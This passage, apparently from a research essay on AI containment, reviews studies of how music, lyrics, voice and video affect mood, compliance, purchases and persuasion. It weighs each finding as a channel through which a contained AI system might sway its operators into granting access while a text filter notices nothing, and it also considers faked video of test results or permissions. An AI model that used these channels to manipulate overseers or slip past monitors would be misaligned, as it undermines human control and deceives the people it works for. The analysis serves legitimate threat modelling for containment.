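| | Arousal | 59 in all | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.53) |
| Terry and colleagues | Valence | 139 in all | 0.48 (0.39 to 0.56) |
| | Heart rate | 139 in all | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.16) |
| Liu (listening only) | State anxiety | 10 | −0.32 (−0.45 to −0.18) |
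| | Emotional wellbeing | 7 | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.45) |
| Adiasto and colleagues | Recovery from stress | 14 | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.52) |

A negative number for anxiety means listeners were less anxious. Most of the effects on feelings fall between small and medium. The effect on recovery from stress could be zero, and in healthy people it may be close to zero.

Exercise is a favourable setting for music because hard effort is unpleasant and a song can distract from it. An engineer at a desk has less discomfort to relieve. However, in the 2025 meta-analysis of exercise, who selected the music made no significant difference, which is more worrying for containment. If that holds elsewhere, a track could improve a listener's mood even if she didn't choose it. The results on stress point weakly the other way, with an effect of 0.34 for music that participants chose and 0.03 for music that experimenters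 chose, but both intervals are wide and include zero.

Results for anxiety varied moderately between studies (*I*² = 56%). Liu also found larger emotional benefits in clinical groups and older people than in healthy younger adults, so the average of 0.32 may be too high for a typical reviewer of AI outputs.

In the stress experiments, *I*² was 89%. Adiasto and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects between studies at 0.71, a standard deviation of about 0.84. If those effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.15, music would do worse than the control condition in roughly four studies out of ten.

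Individual experiments in that review produced conflicting results. In two experiments, Groarke and colleagues (2020) played *Weightless*, a slow piece by the band Marconi Union, to people who had just done a stressful task. In the first, listeners ended up less anxious than the control group, with an effect size of 0.78. In the second, they ended up somewhat more anxious, with an effect size of −0.39, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results for the stress hormone cortisol conflict too. Khalfa and colleagues (2003) tested 17 people and found that cortisol fell faster with music. Koelsch and colleagues (2016) tested 143 people after a breath of air rich in carbon dioxide and found that cortisol was higher in the music group, although those listeners reported a better mood.

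Research on mood induction, in which psychologists deliberately put people in a particular mood, finds larger effects. *The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) pooled 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found an average effect of 1.32, more than three times the exercise figure for valence. This average covers every kind of induction, including film clips, sad memories and music, and effectiveness varied with the method. It indicates what researchers can achieve when the whole purpose of a session is to change mood, and is not an estimate of the effect of a song.

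Joseph and colleagues also found that people react more strongly to negative material than to positive. Researchers studying exercise, anxiety and stress have mostly tested whether music helps, so they have rarely tried to make people feel worse. A system trying to make a listener uneasy or irritable might have a larger effect than these averages suggest, though the averages offer little evidence either way.

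### Fast and slow pieces

A contained system that plays music chooses between tracks, so a comparison of two contrasting pieces is more relevant to it than a comparison of music with silence. Psychologists have often compared recordings of the first movement of Mozart's sonata for two pianos, K. 448, which is fast and in a major key, and the *Adagio in G minor* attributed to Albinoni, which is slow and in a minor key. Fast tempo tends to raise arousal and a major key tends to improve mood, and experimenters have produced both effects by altering the tempo and key of a single piece. A composer can therefore use tempo and key to control arousal and mood somewhat separately.

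Vincenzi, Borella and colleagues (2022), in *Music Listening, Emotion, and Cognition in Older Adults*, randomly assigned 132 people aged 65 to 75 to hear the Mozart, the Albinoni or a spoken account of the invention of television. Half of each group listened for about two and a half minutes and half for about eight, which made six groups of 22. Participants rated their arousal and mood from 1 to 9 before and after listening, using simple pictures as a guide.

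| What participants heard | Arousal, before → after | Mood, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart, short | 4.59 → 5.14 | 6.55 → 6.68 |
| Mozart, long | 4.27 → 5.36 | 5.18 → 7.82 |
| Albinoni, short | 5.05 → 3.09 | 6.46 → 6.22 |
| Albinoni, long | 4.18 → 3.32 | 6.36 → 6.59 |
| Talk, short | 4.73 → 4.59 | 6.14 → 5.86 |
| Talk, long | 4.09 → 4.09 | 5.96 → 5.73 |

Arousal rose after the Mozart and fell after the Albinoni, at both lengths. Afterwards, the Mozart groups averaged about two points higher than the Albinoni groups, a large effect size of about 1.0. By the earlier conversion, that would carry about 0.16 bits per play. Two very different tracks can evidently produce a larger difference in arousal than the average difference between music and no music.

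Mood improved only after the long version of the Mozart. The gain of 2.64 points may overstate the music's effect, because that group started in a worse mood than the others, and people who start unusually low tend to drift back towards their normal level. That drift cannot explain the whole gain, because the group also finished well above the others. A second experiment with the same pieces, and groups that start in more similar moods, would help establish the size of the effect.

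Vincenzi and colleagues also tested working memory by asking people to repeat a sequence of taps in reverse order. Those who heard the Mozart improved, while the other groups did not. Earlier research on younger adults had attributed such gains to mood and arousal. Music also changed how this older group felt, but those whose mood or arousal rose most did not improve more than the rest. Mood and arousal therefore did not appear to explain the improvement, which makes evidence that a track alters mood a weak basis for predicting its other effects.

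### Emotion in the music and emotion in the listener

The Albinoni is an example of music whose emotion listeners can recognise without feeling it. Researchers choose it because it sounds clearly sad, but its listeners were only calmer afterwards, not in a worse mood. The participants' age may be part of the reason, since older people tend to attend less to negative material and have more difficulty recognising negative emotions in music.

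Listeners do feel emotion in response to music. Nummenmaa (2021) points out that their responses have many of the usual marks of emotion, including distinct feelings, expressions, impulses to act and changes in the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and sweating. But questionnaire answers can mix the emotion listeners feel with the emotion they perceive in the music. Someone asked how sad she feels after hearing a mournful piece may partly be describing the piece.

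The distinction matters for anyone checking a contained system's music. A program that labels tracks as happy or sad measures what the music expresses, so it could pass a piece as harmlessly melancholy when it actually makes listeners calm and less alert. The listeners might not notice anything odd.

### Everyday listening

Laboratory participants sit still, wear headphones and have little else to attend to. Taruffi's study is a useful check on laboratory results because its 26 participants listened on their own phones over ten days. They were asked to listen alone twice a day to five minutes of music from a list of 41 instrumental pieces that Taruffi had chosen as positive and relaxing. They reported their mood in an app at the start and again after five minutes if the music was still playing.

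On a scale from −3 to +3, average valence rose from 0.81 to 0.91 and average arousal from 0.03 to 0.18. These changes are about 0.07 and 0.10 standard deviations of the initial ratings, a quarter or less of the average changes for exercise. When people answered the same questions in the app five minutes apart without music, both ratings fell slightly, but not significantly.

Even the small rise in valence is uncertain. Taruffi reports a probability of 0.04 that chance alone would produce such a result, but that figure fits a one-sided test, which considers only improvement. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.09. The calculation also treated some 225 pairs of ratings from 26 people as independent. People completed a second report in only about half of the sessions they began, so the data may leave out occasions when they disliked the music and turned it off.

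Strong feelings of any kind tend to fade in a few minutes, and a before-and-after comparison also cannot separate this from the effect of the music. On the 14 occasions when people began by describing themselves as worried, the intensity of the worry fell from 1.00 to 0.36, which is consistent with the music relaxing them. But on the 19 occasions when they began calm, calmness fell too, from 1.31 to 0.63, and relaxing music should not have that effect.

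In Taruffi's preliminary ratings, the same pieces had an average felt valence of 1.58 on the same scale. That average is high partly because Taruffi selected pieces that scored well. The raters also answered a different question. Asking how a piece makes someone feel directs attention to the piece, whereas a person's current mood also reflects how she slept and what happened at work. Those other influences would be present when someone made a decision about a system's access.

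### Demand effects, weak controls and missing studies

Participants in an experiment often guess what the researchers hope to find, and may adjust their answers to match. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Music experiments are especially prone to it because researchers can't hide the music from listeners. A person who hears cheerful Mozart between two identical mood questionnaires may report a better mood because she wants to be helpful, or because she believes that Mozart cheers people up.

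In the meta-analysis of exercise studies by Terry and colleagues, music had a clear effect on reported valence but no significant effect on heart rate. Demand effects would produce this pattern, because people can change their ratings to please an experimenter much more easily than they can change their heart rate. There are other explanations, however. During hard exercise, effort largely determines heart rate, and a person can feel better without any change in pulse. The effects of stimulating and relaxing tracks on heart rate could also cancel out in the average.

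In *Music during anaerobic exercise in physically active adults*, Qiu, Teng and colleagues (2026) took expectations into account when they graded the evidence from 21 studies of short, intense exercise. They rated the certainty of all their results as low or very low. Music raised ratings on the Feeling Scale, which runs from −5 to +5, by 0.75 points (interval 0.35 to 1.15). Heart rate was about five beats a minute higher with music, but that result became uncertain when they removed the studies with a high risk of bias.

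The results of the dopamine experiment are harder to dismiss. Participants' ratings rose with one drug and fell with the other. A wish to please could hardly have caused this, because they heard music in every session and did not know which pill they had taken. The remaining weakness is that people can sometimes tell that they have taken a drug, a concern that Mas-Herrero and colleagues raise about earlier experiments with opioids.

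The choice of control condition can also make music's effects look larger. In the Mozart experiment, mood fell a little among people who listened to the talk about television, so part of music's advantage may come from the talk being dull. Silence is not always a neutral comparison either. After Labbé and colleagues (2007) gave people a stressful test, those who sat in silence or heard classical music ended up more relaxed than those who heard heavy metal. In an office where people already wear headphones, the fair comparison for a contained system's song would be whatever they would otherwise have played.

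Finally, journals and researchers are more likely to publish experiments that found an effect. Small studies with disappointing results then go unpublished, which makes the published average too high. Egger's test checks for this by measuring whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. For anxiety, Liu's test covered 22 studies, including structured music programmes as well as plain listening, and gave a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Liu treats this as a possible sign of missing studies. If some are missing, the true effect on anxiety is smaller than 0.32.

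### How long the effect lasts

Two and a half minutes of the Albinoni were enough to lower arousal, while mood improved only among people who heard eight minutes of Mozart. Across the stress experiments, where the music lasted two to 45 minutes, Adiasto and colleagues found no sign that longer listening worked better, but the results varied so much that they could easily have missed a benefit.

Much less is known about what happens after the music stops. Vincenzi and colleagues collected their mood ratings straight after the recording, and Taruffi collected the second set while the music was still playing. Neither tracked mood over the next few hours. Heart rate and blood pressure usually return to normal on their own within 30 to 60 minutes of a stressful event, so music that speeds up recovery may leave no difference an hour later.

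A single track would therefore be most useful to a contained system if it played during or shortly before a decision. The system might not control that timing, since an operator could approve a song on Monday and hear it again on Thursday. Background music that plays all day would avoid this problem, but listeners may get used to it.

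## What music without understood words does to behaviour

A change of mood may not lead to a change in behaviour, so researchers have also measured how music affects purchases, gifts and favours. Experiments with instrumental music, or with songs in a language the listeners do not understand, are the most relevant to containment because a text filter would have nothing useful to read. Helpful or hostile lyrics can also influence behaviour, but a filter can read them.

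### Two experiments on a harmful favour

Ziv (2015), in *Music and compliance*, tested whether pleasant background music makes people more willing to harm a third person when someone asks them to. Jarrett (2015), in *Background positive music increases people’s willingness to do others harm*, reports that 120 students took part in the first experiment. They came one at a time to what they thought was a study of background music and thinking, and underlined the vowels in a passage of text. According to Pacific Standard's *The Dark Side of Music*, a quarter of them worked in silence and the rest heard one of three cheerful pieces.

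With the music still playing, the male researcher asked the participant, as a favour, to phone another student and say that he had left. He explained that she had come to the college specially to take part, because she needed the credit to complete her course, but he did not feel like seeing her. If the participant agreed, the researcher pretended to receive a message that the student was not coming, so nobody had to make the call.

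In the second experiment, a female researcher recruited 63 volunteers in the student cafeteria and played them either one song or no music. She asked each participant to phone a student and say that the researcher wasn't there. The student had missed a whole semester through illness and had come to collect the course notes the researcher had promised her, but the researcher no longer felt like handing them over.

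| Experiment | Agreed with music | Agreed in silence | Difference in points (95% interval) | Bits per listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59 of 90 (65.6%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 26 (5 to 46) | 0.05 |
| Second | 27 of 33 (81.8%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 48 (27 to 70) | 0.18 |

The counts are those that fit the published percentages. The last column gives the mutual information between the sound and the participant's answer, treating music and silence as equally likely. By the earlier conversion, a large effect on mood corresponds to only 0.11 bits, so 0.18 bits is a lot for a song's effect on a decision.

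The three pieces in the first experiment differed in whether participants knew them and could understand the lyrics. James Brown's *I Got You (I Feel Good)* was familiar and in English. Elvis Crespo's *Suavemente* was also familiar, but participants could not understand its Spanish lyrics. *Pink Polyester*, by the Boston Horns, was an instrumental that participants enjoyed but did not know. Only the two familiar songs increased compliance. Ziv used *Suavemente* again in the second experiment.

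*Suavemente* matters most of the three for containment. Transcribing and translating the song would not help a filter, because the meaning of the words cannot have persuaded people who did not understand them.

### Why the mechanism is unknown

Ziv also gave participants a mood questionnaire and found no difference between those who heard music and those who did not. This is surprising if the music worked by cheering people up, because for mood alone to account for the 0.18 bits, the two groups' moods in the second experiment would have had to differ by an effect size of about 1.1. A questionnaire given to 63 people should detect a difference that large. Either the music worked mainly through something other than mood, the questionnaire was a poor measure, or the true effect on compliance is much smaller than 48 points.

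Ziv suggested that hearing familiar, pleasant music together may make participant and researcher feel closer to each other. She did not test this, because asking participants how much they liked the researcher would have seemed out of place.

The researchers who made the requests could also hear whether music was playing, and they may have asked more warmly, or with less embarrassment, when it was. If so, part of the effect came from the music's influence on the person asking. Playing everyone the same recorded request would rule this out.

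Ziv interprets the results as showing that good music can make people do bad things, but that is only one reading. The participants harmed a stranger while doing a favour for someone standing in front of them. The experiments included no harmless request for comparison, so they cannot show whether the music made participants more willing to harm or more willing to oblige. The distinction matters little for containment, since an engineer might approve a risky request just to oblige a colleague.

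### How far to trust the result

The intervals in the table are wide, and the claim about familiarity is weaker than the overall result. It depends on comparing groups of about 30, and the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 25 points. The unfamiliar instrumental could have raised compliance by 15 points without Ziv detecting it. The familiar songs differed significantly from silence and the instrumental did not, but to show that familiarity matters, Ziv would need a clear difference between the songs and the instrumental.

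Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment. *The Music of Power*, a bachelor's thesis (Buratto, 2022), describes a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. Only about a quarter of the social psychology effects held up, compared with half of the cognitive psychology effects. Ziv's experiments are in social psychology, used small groups and found surprisingly large effects, so a repeat would probably find a smaller effect or none.

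Buratto herself tried to replicate a related experiment. In 2015, Hsu and colleagues reported that music that makes people feel powerful also gives them an illusion of control. They asked participants to imagine they could win money by predicting the roll of a die, then asked whether they would rather roll it themselves or let the experimenter do it. Buratto registered her plan in advance and tested 30 people. Of those who heard "powerful" songs, 80% chose to roll the die themselves, compared with 86.7% of those who heard the other songs.

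This failure is weak evidence too. Buratto had planned to test 75 people. She had to choose new songs because the original paper did not list all the songs it used and its corresponding author did not reply. A calculation error then put one wrong song in each group. Nearly everyone wanted to roll the die, which left little room for powerful music to increase the number. Incomplete song lists are a problem for the whole field because they make music experiments hard to repeat.

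### Slow music in shops

Experiments in shops have much larger samples and measure real spending. In 1982, Ronald Milliman reported a nine-week experiment in one supermarket. According to Retail Design Lab's *Speed of movement of the consumer*, he used instrumental music and found that shoppers walked more slowly when it played at about 72 beats a minute than at 92 or more. They also bought more at the slower tempo, presumably because they spent longer among the shelves. Music can work this way without changing what shoppers believe or want, and without their noticing it.

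Later researchers tried to reproduce the effect. *Effects of music in service environments* (Herrington, 1996) varied tempo and volume in another supermarket. *It is all in the mix* (Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested four sets of pop and rock songs in three Swiss department stores, combining slow or fast tempo with a major or minor key. The largest trial so far, *Background Music in Retail* (Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman, 2025), assigned all 140 Dutch shops of a beauty chain to slow or fast playlists that were otherwise alike.

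| Study | Setting | Sales with slow music, compared with fast |
|---|---|---|
| Milliman | 1 supermarket, 9 weeks | 38.2% higher |
| Herrington | 1 supermarket, 140 shoppers | No observable difference |
| Knoferle and colleagues | 3 department stores, 12 days | 12% higher in a minor key, no difference in a major key |
| Krywuczky and colleagues | 140 shops, 6 weeks | No significant difference |

Milliman's figure is probably much too high. Knoferle and colleagues point out that he did not report adjusting for outside influences such as the weather, or for repeated measurements in the same place. Their own 12% is also uncertain. Each playlist ran on only three days, the same days in all three stores, so one unusually busy Saturday could have affected all of a playlist's results. They adjusted for the week, the day of the week and the weather, but they analysed hourly sales from 60 checkouts,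 which can make 12 days of evidence look like much more.

The Dutch trial is the most informative. Krywuczky and colleagues report turnover in disguised units to protect the retailer. Slow music changed weekly turnover by an estimated −7 units (95% interval about −41 to 26) in shops that took roughly 200 to 500 units a week. An increase of 38% is therefore very unlikely, but an increase of a few per cent is still possible.

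Slow music did increase sales to members of the chain's loyalty programme by about 4%. Krywuczky and colleagues had predicted a stronger effect on members, who visit more often and hear more of the music. However, the measure of members' sales was higher in the types of shop with lower turnover, so it may reflect members' share of sales. If so, slow music did not necessarily lead members to spend more.

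### French music and French wine

Other shop experiments tested whether music can steer people towards a particular product. In *The influence of in-store music on wine selections*, North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999) played stereotypically French and German music on alternate days beside a display of French and German wines in an English supermarket. The wines were similar in price and sweetness. Associated Press' *Study Pairs Wine Type With Music* reports that the French music included "The Marseillaise" and cancan music, and the German music included beer-hall songs. The display sold 82 bottles in two weeks.

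| Music | French bottles | German bottles | Share French |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| German | 12 | 22 | 35% |

The Decision Lab's *How in-store music increased French wine sales by 330%* gives the same four numbers but swaps the 8 and the 12. The arrangement here matches the percentages in Agnew's *Can music influence what we buy?*

In this table, the music conveys about 0.18 bits of information about each bottle's nationality, the same as in Ziv's second experiment. If the bottles were independent, the 95% interval for the 48-point difference would run from 29 to 67. But the music changed only once a day, so anything else unusual about a day would affect all the bottles sold that day. *Wine psychology*, a review, notes that the data set behind this famous result can seem very small today, though it mentions a more recent neuroscience study that reproduced the effect of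 musical genre on wine selection.

The researchers questioned 44 of the buyers. Only one mentioned the music without prompting, and six agreed when asked directly that it had influenced them. According to the New York Times (1997), these buyers generally preferred French wine, yet German wine sold better on days with German music. If the effect is real, it fits the definition of manipulation fairly well, because the music gave shoppers no reason to prefer either wine and most did not notice its influence.

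The proposed mechanism is priming: music brings related knowledge to mind, which makes a matching product easier to think of. Later studies found similar patterns. Agnew describes a university cafeteria that sold more chicken parmesan when Italian music played and more paella when flamenco did. Areni's *The influence of background music on shopping behavior* found that classical music led customers in an American wine shop to choose more expensive bottles than Top-Forty hits did, but not to buy more of them. Some well-known priming experiments outside music have failed to replicate, so the mechanism is uncertain.

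*Calibrating 30 Years of Experimental Research* (Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, 2017) combined 66 studies of music, scent and colour in shops and similar places, with 15,621 participants. Where music played, people reported more pleasure and satisfaction and stronger intentions to buy or return. In a statement published by idw, Roschk described the effects of music, scent and colour as generally small to medium. Stated intentions are easier to shift than purchases, so the effect on what people buy is probably smaller.

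### Cooperation

An engineer who reviews an AI system's requests is at work rather than shopping. In *The sound of cooperation*, Kniffin, Yan and colleagues (2016) studied workplace music by having students play a cooperation game for small sums of money. In each of 20 rounds, three anonymous players received ten tokens each and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among them. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each player ended the round with 15. But each token a player contributed returned only half a token to that player, so an individual always earned more by keeping tokens.

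In the main experiment, 188 students played the game while hearing happy songs, unhappy songs or no music. Those who heard happy songs contributed about 1.7 tokens more per round than those in silence, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.6. Unhappy songs made no clear difference. In an earlier experiment with 78 students, contributions also tended to be higher with happy songs than with unhappy ones, but the difference was significant in only one of the five rounds that the paper reports separately.

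These songs do not meet the condition that listeners cannot understand the words. The happy set included "Yellow Submarine" and "Walking on Sunshine", which are in English and which most of the students probably knew. The unhappy songs were little-known heavy metal, so the two sets differed in familiarity, rhythm and lyrics as well as cheerfulness. Everyone in a session heard the same music, and the smaller experiment had only four sessions, so any other difference between sessions could look like an effect of the music.

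Average mood halfway through the game, on a scale from 4 to 20, was 14.9 with happy songs, 14.4 in silence and 12.2 with unhappy songs. Happy songs made people more generous but barely changed their mood compared with silence, and unhappy songs worsened their mood without making them less generous. Kniffin and colleagues found that people gave about 0.1 tokens more for each extra point on the mood scale, which is far too little to explain the effect of the happy songs. As in Ziv's experiments, people's reported moods were a poor guide to how the music affected their behaviour.

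### Sad music and willingness to help

Wu, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Tunes that move us*, found a different pattern with instrumental music. Their 42 students read 21 short stories about people in mild difficulty, such as a woman on a bus whose phone dies before she can pay. During each story, they heard 30 seconds of happy piano music, sad piano music or white noise. Afterwards they saw the stories again in silence and rated how willing they would be to help.

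On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to help was 5.75 for stories with sad music, 5.36 with happy music and 5.46 with white noise. Wu and colleagues then separately tested the two features that make music sound sad, key and tempo. With tempo held constant, 28 students were more willing to help after pieces in a minor key (5.89) than in a major key (5.53). With key controlled, tempo changed how aroused another 28 students felt, but their willingness to help was almost the same after fast pieces (5.31) as after slow ones (5.27).

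None of the participants recognised any of the pieces, so unfamiliar instrumental music can apparently affect what people say they would do. The effect persisted when participants gave their ratings without music, possibly because sad music had deepened their sympathy for the person in the story while they were first reading it. If so, the effect depended on the match between the music and the story, and sad music would not necessarily help someone asking for a routine signature.

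However, these were ratings of imaginary situations, so participants gave up nothing by saying they would help. Every participant also heard more than one kind of music and could have guessed the purpose. Other evidence on wordless music is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which uplifting music did not increase pretend donations compared with silence. In their earlier research, tempo affected choices between money now and money later but key did not, so a feature of music that affects one kind of decision may not affect another.

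### Risk and careful judgement

Kniffin and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments. Au and colleagues (2003) found that people in a trading simulation took fewer risks and felt less confident when they heard unpleasant music. Brooks and Schweitzer (2011) made people anxious before a negotiation by playing the wordless theme from the film *Psycho*, and the anxious negotiators did worse. Unpleasant music could therefore be useful to a contained AI system, although people can usually turn it off.

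Music may also make people less careful, whatever it sounds like. The British Psychological Society describes a study of just over 100,000 decisions in which people chose faster and less accurately with music than in silence. Tempo made no difference. An engineer looking for a subtle fault in a proposal might do better without music. But ordinary music seems to have the same effect, so a contained system's song would add little in an office where people already listen to the radio.

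### Choices already on offer

In all these experiments, music altered how people made a choice that someone else had arranged. Ziv's participants had to answer a request, the shoppers had come to buy things, and the students in the cooperation game had to divide their tokens. None of the experiments tested whether music can lead a person to think of doing something new, such as connecting an isolated computer to a network, and then do it.

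Music also seems to matter less when people already know what they want. The Independent quotes Adrian North, who led the wine study, as saying that background music would not affect a shopper who came in for a particular wine, but would influence one without strong preferences. Strefa Psychologii Muzyki's *About wine with music in the background* extends this to decisions that need a lot of thought, citing a remark by North and Hargreaves that hearing Vivaldi is unlikely to make anyone buy a Ferrari instead of a Porsche. Both expectations are reasonable, but the wine study did not test them.

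An engineer who finds a request borderline is more like the shopper with no preference than the one who came for a particular bottle, whom an engineer with a firm rule against giving a system network access resembles. In Ziv's first experiment, music multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 2.9. The same multiplier would raise an approval rate of 1% to about 2.8%, but it is likely to be much smaller for someone who refuses 99 requests in 100, because she probably has clear reasons.

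### Familiarity, and who makes the request

If Ziv's result for the instrumental holds up, a newly composed piece would do little to make people more obliging on first hearing, because it would be unfamiliar. Herrington similarly found that shoppers' liking for the music influenced how much time and money they spent, but its tempo and volume did not. One reason familiarity could matter, Buratto suggests, is that a well-known sports anthem may make fans feel powerful by reminding them of their team's victories. A system could overcome this unfamiliarity if people enjoyed its music enough to play it for weeks, or if the music imitated a style that already had strong associations, as accordion music made shoppers think of France even if they did not know the tune.

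Through association, music could also steer people only towards things they link with a particular musical style, such as French wine. Granting access to a server has no such style. Pleasant, familiar music may make people more obliging in general, but that would help anyone who asked for something, including a colleague who urged the engineer to refuse.

A system that can play music but cannot speak therefore depends on someone else to make a request that suits it. Such a request could arise without any plot, for example if a colleague proposed giving the system more computing time or a standard form included a question about extending a test. In most of the experiments, the music was still playing when people decided, so its timing would matter too.

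A text filter would not detect that these conditions had been met. Ziv's participants received the same request whether or not they had heard music, so a transcript of it could not have shown which of them the music had influenced.

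## Lyrics, voice and video compared with plain text

Most popular songs and videos contain words, so operators who let a contained system produce either are letting it communicate in words, although a text filter can at least check a transcript. How much more dangerous these formats are than plain text then depends on how much more persuasive a message is when people hear or watch it than when they read it. Text is already hard to beat, because AI systems now persuade people in writing better than skilled humans do.

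### How persuasive AI text is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political. The percentage-point shift is the difference between the groups' final ratings, adjusted for their starting ratings.

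The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their shift (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
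| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI produced a shift of 13 or 14 points, depending on the experiment. The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but were not clearly more persuasive.

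In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. Both kinds of effect faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's shift had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new gift.

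### Why the AI's lead depends on bandwidth

The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters in some conversations, with a target of 51 words after a 92-second wait. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

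This is unusually direct evidence about bandwidth, because the restriction narrowed the channel without changing the persuader. Fifty-one words every 92 seconds is 33 words a minute, or about 3 bits a second by the earlier estimate of one bit per character. Without the restriction, reading speed sets the limit, at about 25 bits a second, or 70 seconds for a 294-word reply.

The extra words seem to have persuaded people by adding more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. People who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated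 with persuasion as accurate ones.

The restriction removed two-thirds of the claims but only about 30% of the effect. If an operator slowed a contained system's text to human speed, the system would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

The claims-based explanation is also less certain than the effect of the restriction, because the restriction changed length and delay together and the researchers did not directly control the number of claims. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling chatbots to rely on information made them no more persuasive on average, and made GPT-4.1 considerably less so. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories, is more favourable to the explanation. A version that supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction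 to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, which was not detectably worse than the original. Removing the facts was the only change after which the researchers could not be confident that at least half the effect remained.

Songs are poorly suited to persuasion of this kind. A three-minute pop song has perhaps 300 words, many of them repeated, so it contains about as much as one unrestricted AI reply, and it cannot respond to objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message with one model and 52% more with another. Those figures imply that the fixed messages still shifted opinion by about 7 points, but those messages consisted of arguments.

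### Getting people to listen

Nearly everyone in these experiments took part for pay, and probably wouldn't otherwise have spent 15 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose their own subjects. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot and, for eight weeks, secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

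The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation, which the researchers gave to a different group at the end, moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

The secret campaign's weak result was due in large part to a lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40% of the people in the campaign never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Secrecy alone does not explain the result, because opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations when Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar hidden instructions.

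Music could have an advantage here because people play songs they like over and over without being paid to. An operator who would never reread an essay from a contained system might well keep its best song on a playlist. Any such advantage would come from repetition and reach, which these persuasion trials did not test for music.

### Video and the same words on a page

Chatbots have also persuaded people more than political videos. Chen and colleagues had some people chat with an AI that argued for giving illegal immigrants access to in-state college tuition, while others watched an advocate make the case in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chats raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. Chatbots also had a larger effect on the minimum wage issue, 13.6 points compared with 5.9, but the 5.9 is an adjusted figure from an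 earlier study because a technical fault stopped the video from playing.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that older chatbots were only about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a human, both immediately afterward and five weeks later.

The chatbots in the immigration and minimum-wage experiment typically wrote 614 words per conversation, while someone speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute says only 75 to 150 words in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Because the amount of text differs so much, these results don't show that video is a weak medium. To learn what the pictures and sound add, researchers have to keep the words the same.

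*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared video with text in two experiments with 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 professionally made political advertisements, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, people watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or received nothing.

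| Advantage of video over transcript, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events shown really happened | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |

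Video made people noticeably more confident than text did that an event had happened, but only slightly more likely to agree with the message. Across all the clips, the largest advantage for agreement was smaller than the smallest advantage for belief.

Video's advantage over text in moving agreement was very small, at 0.08 standard deviations, or about a thousandth of a bit per viewing by the earlier conversion. It was larger relative to the effect of text, because the transcripts also had little effect. Reading one moved agreement by 0.07 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second, compared with seeing nothing. Video therefore roughly doubled the effect of the political advertisements. Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that the true difference is smaller, since a transcript is duller to read than an article written for readers.

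The effect on belief could be more useful to a contained system than the effect on agreement. An operator deciding whether to trust the system might care a good deal whether a test succeeded or a colleague gave permission. If the system can produce a realistic video of either, a text filter will process the claim in the transcript but not the footage that makes it convincing. The experiments do not show how well this would work. They used existing advertisements and clips, whereas an operator who knows that the system generates video has an obvious reason to doubt it.

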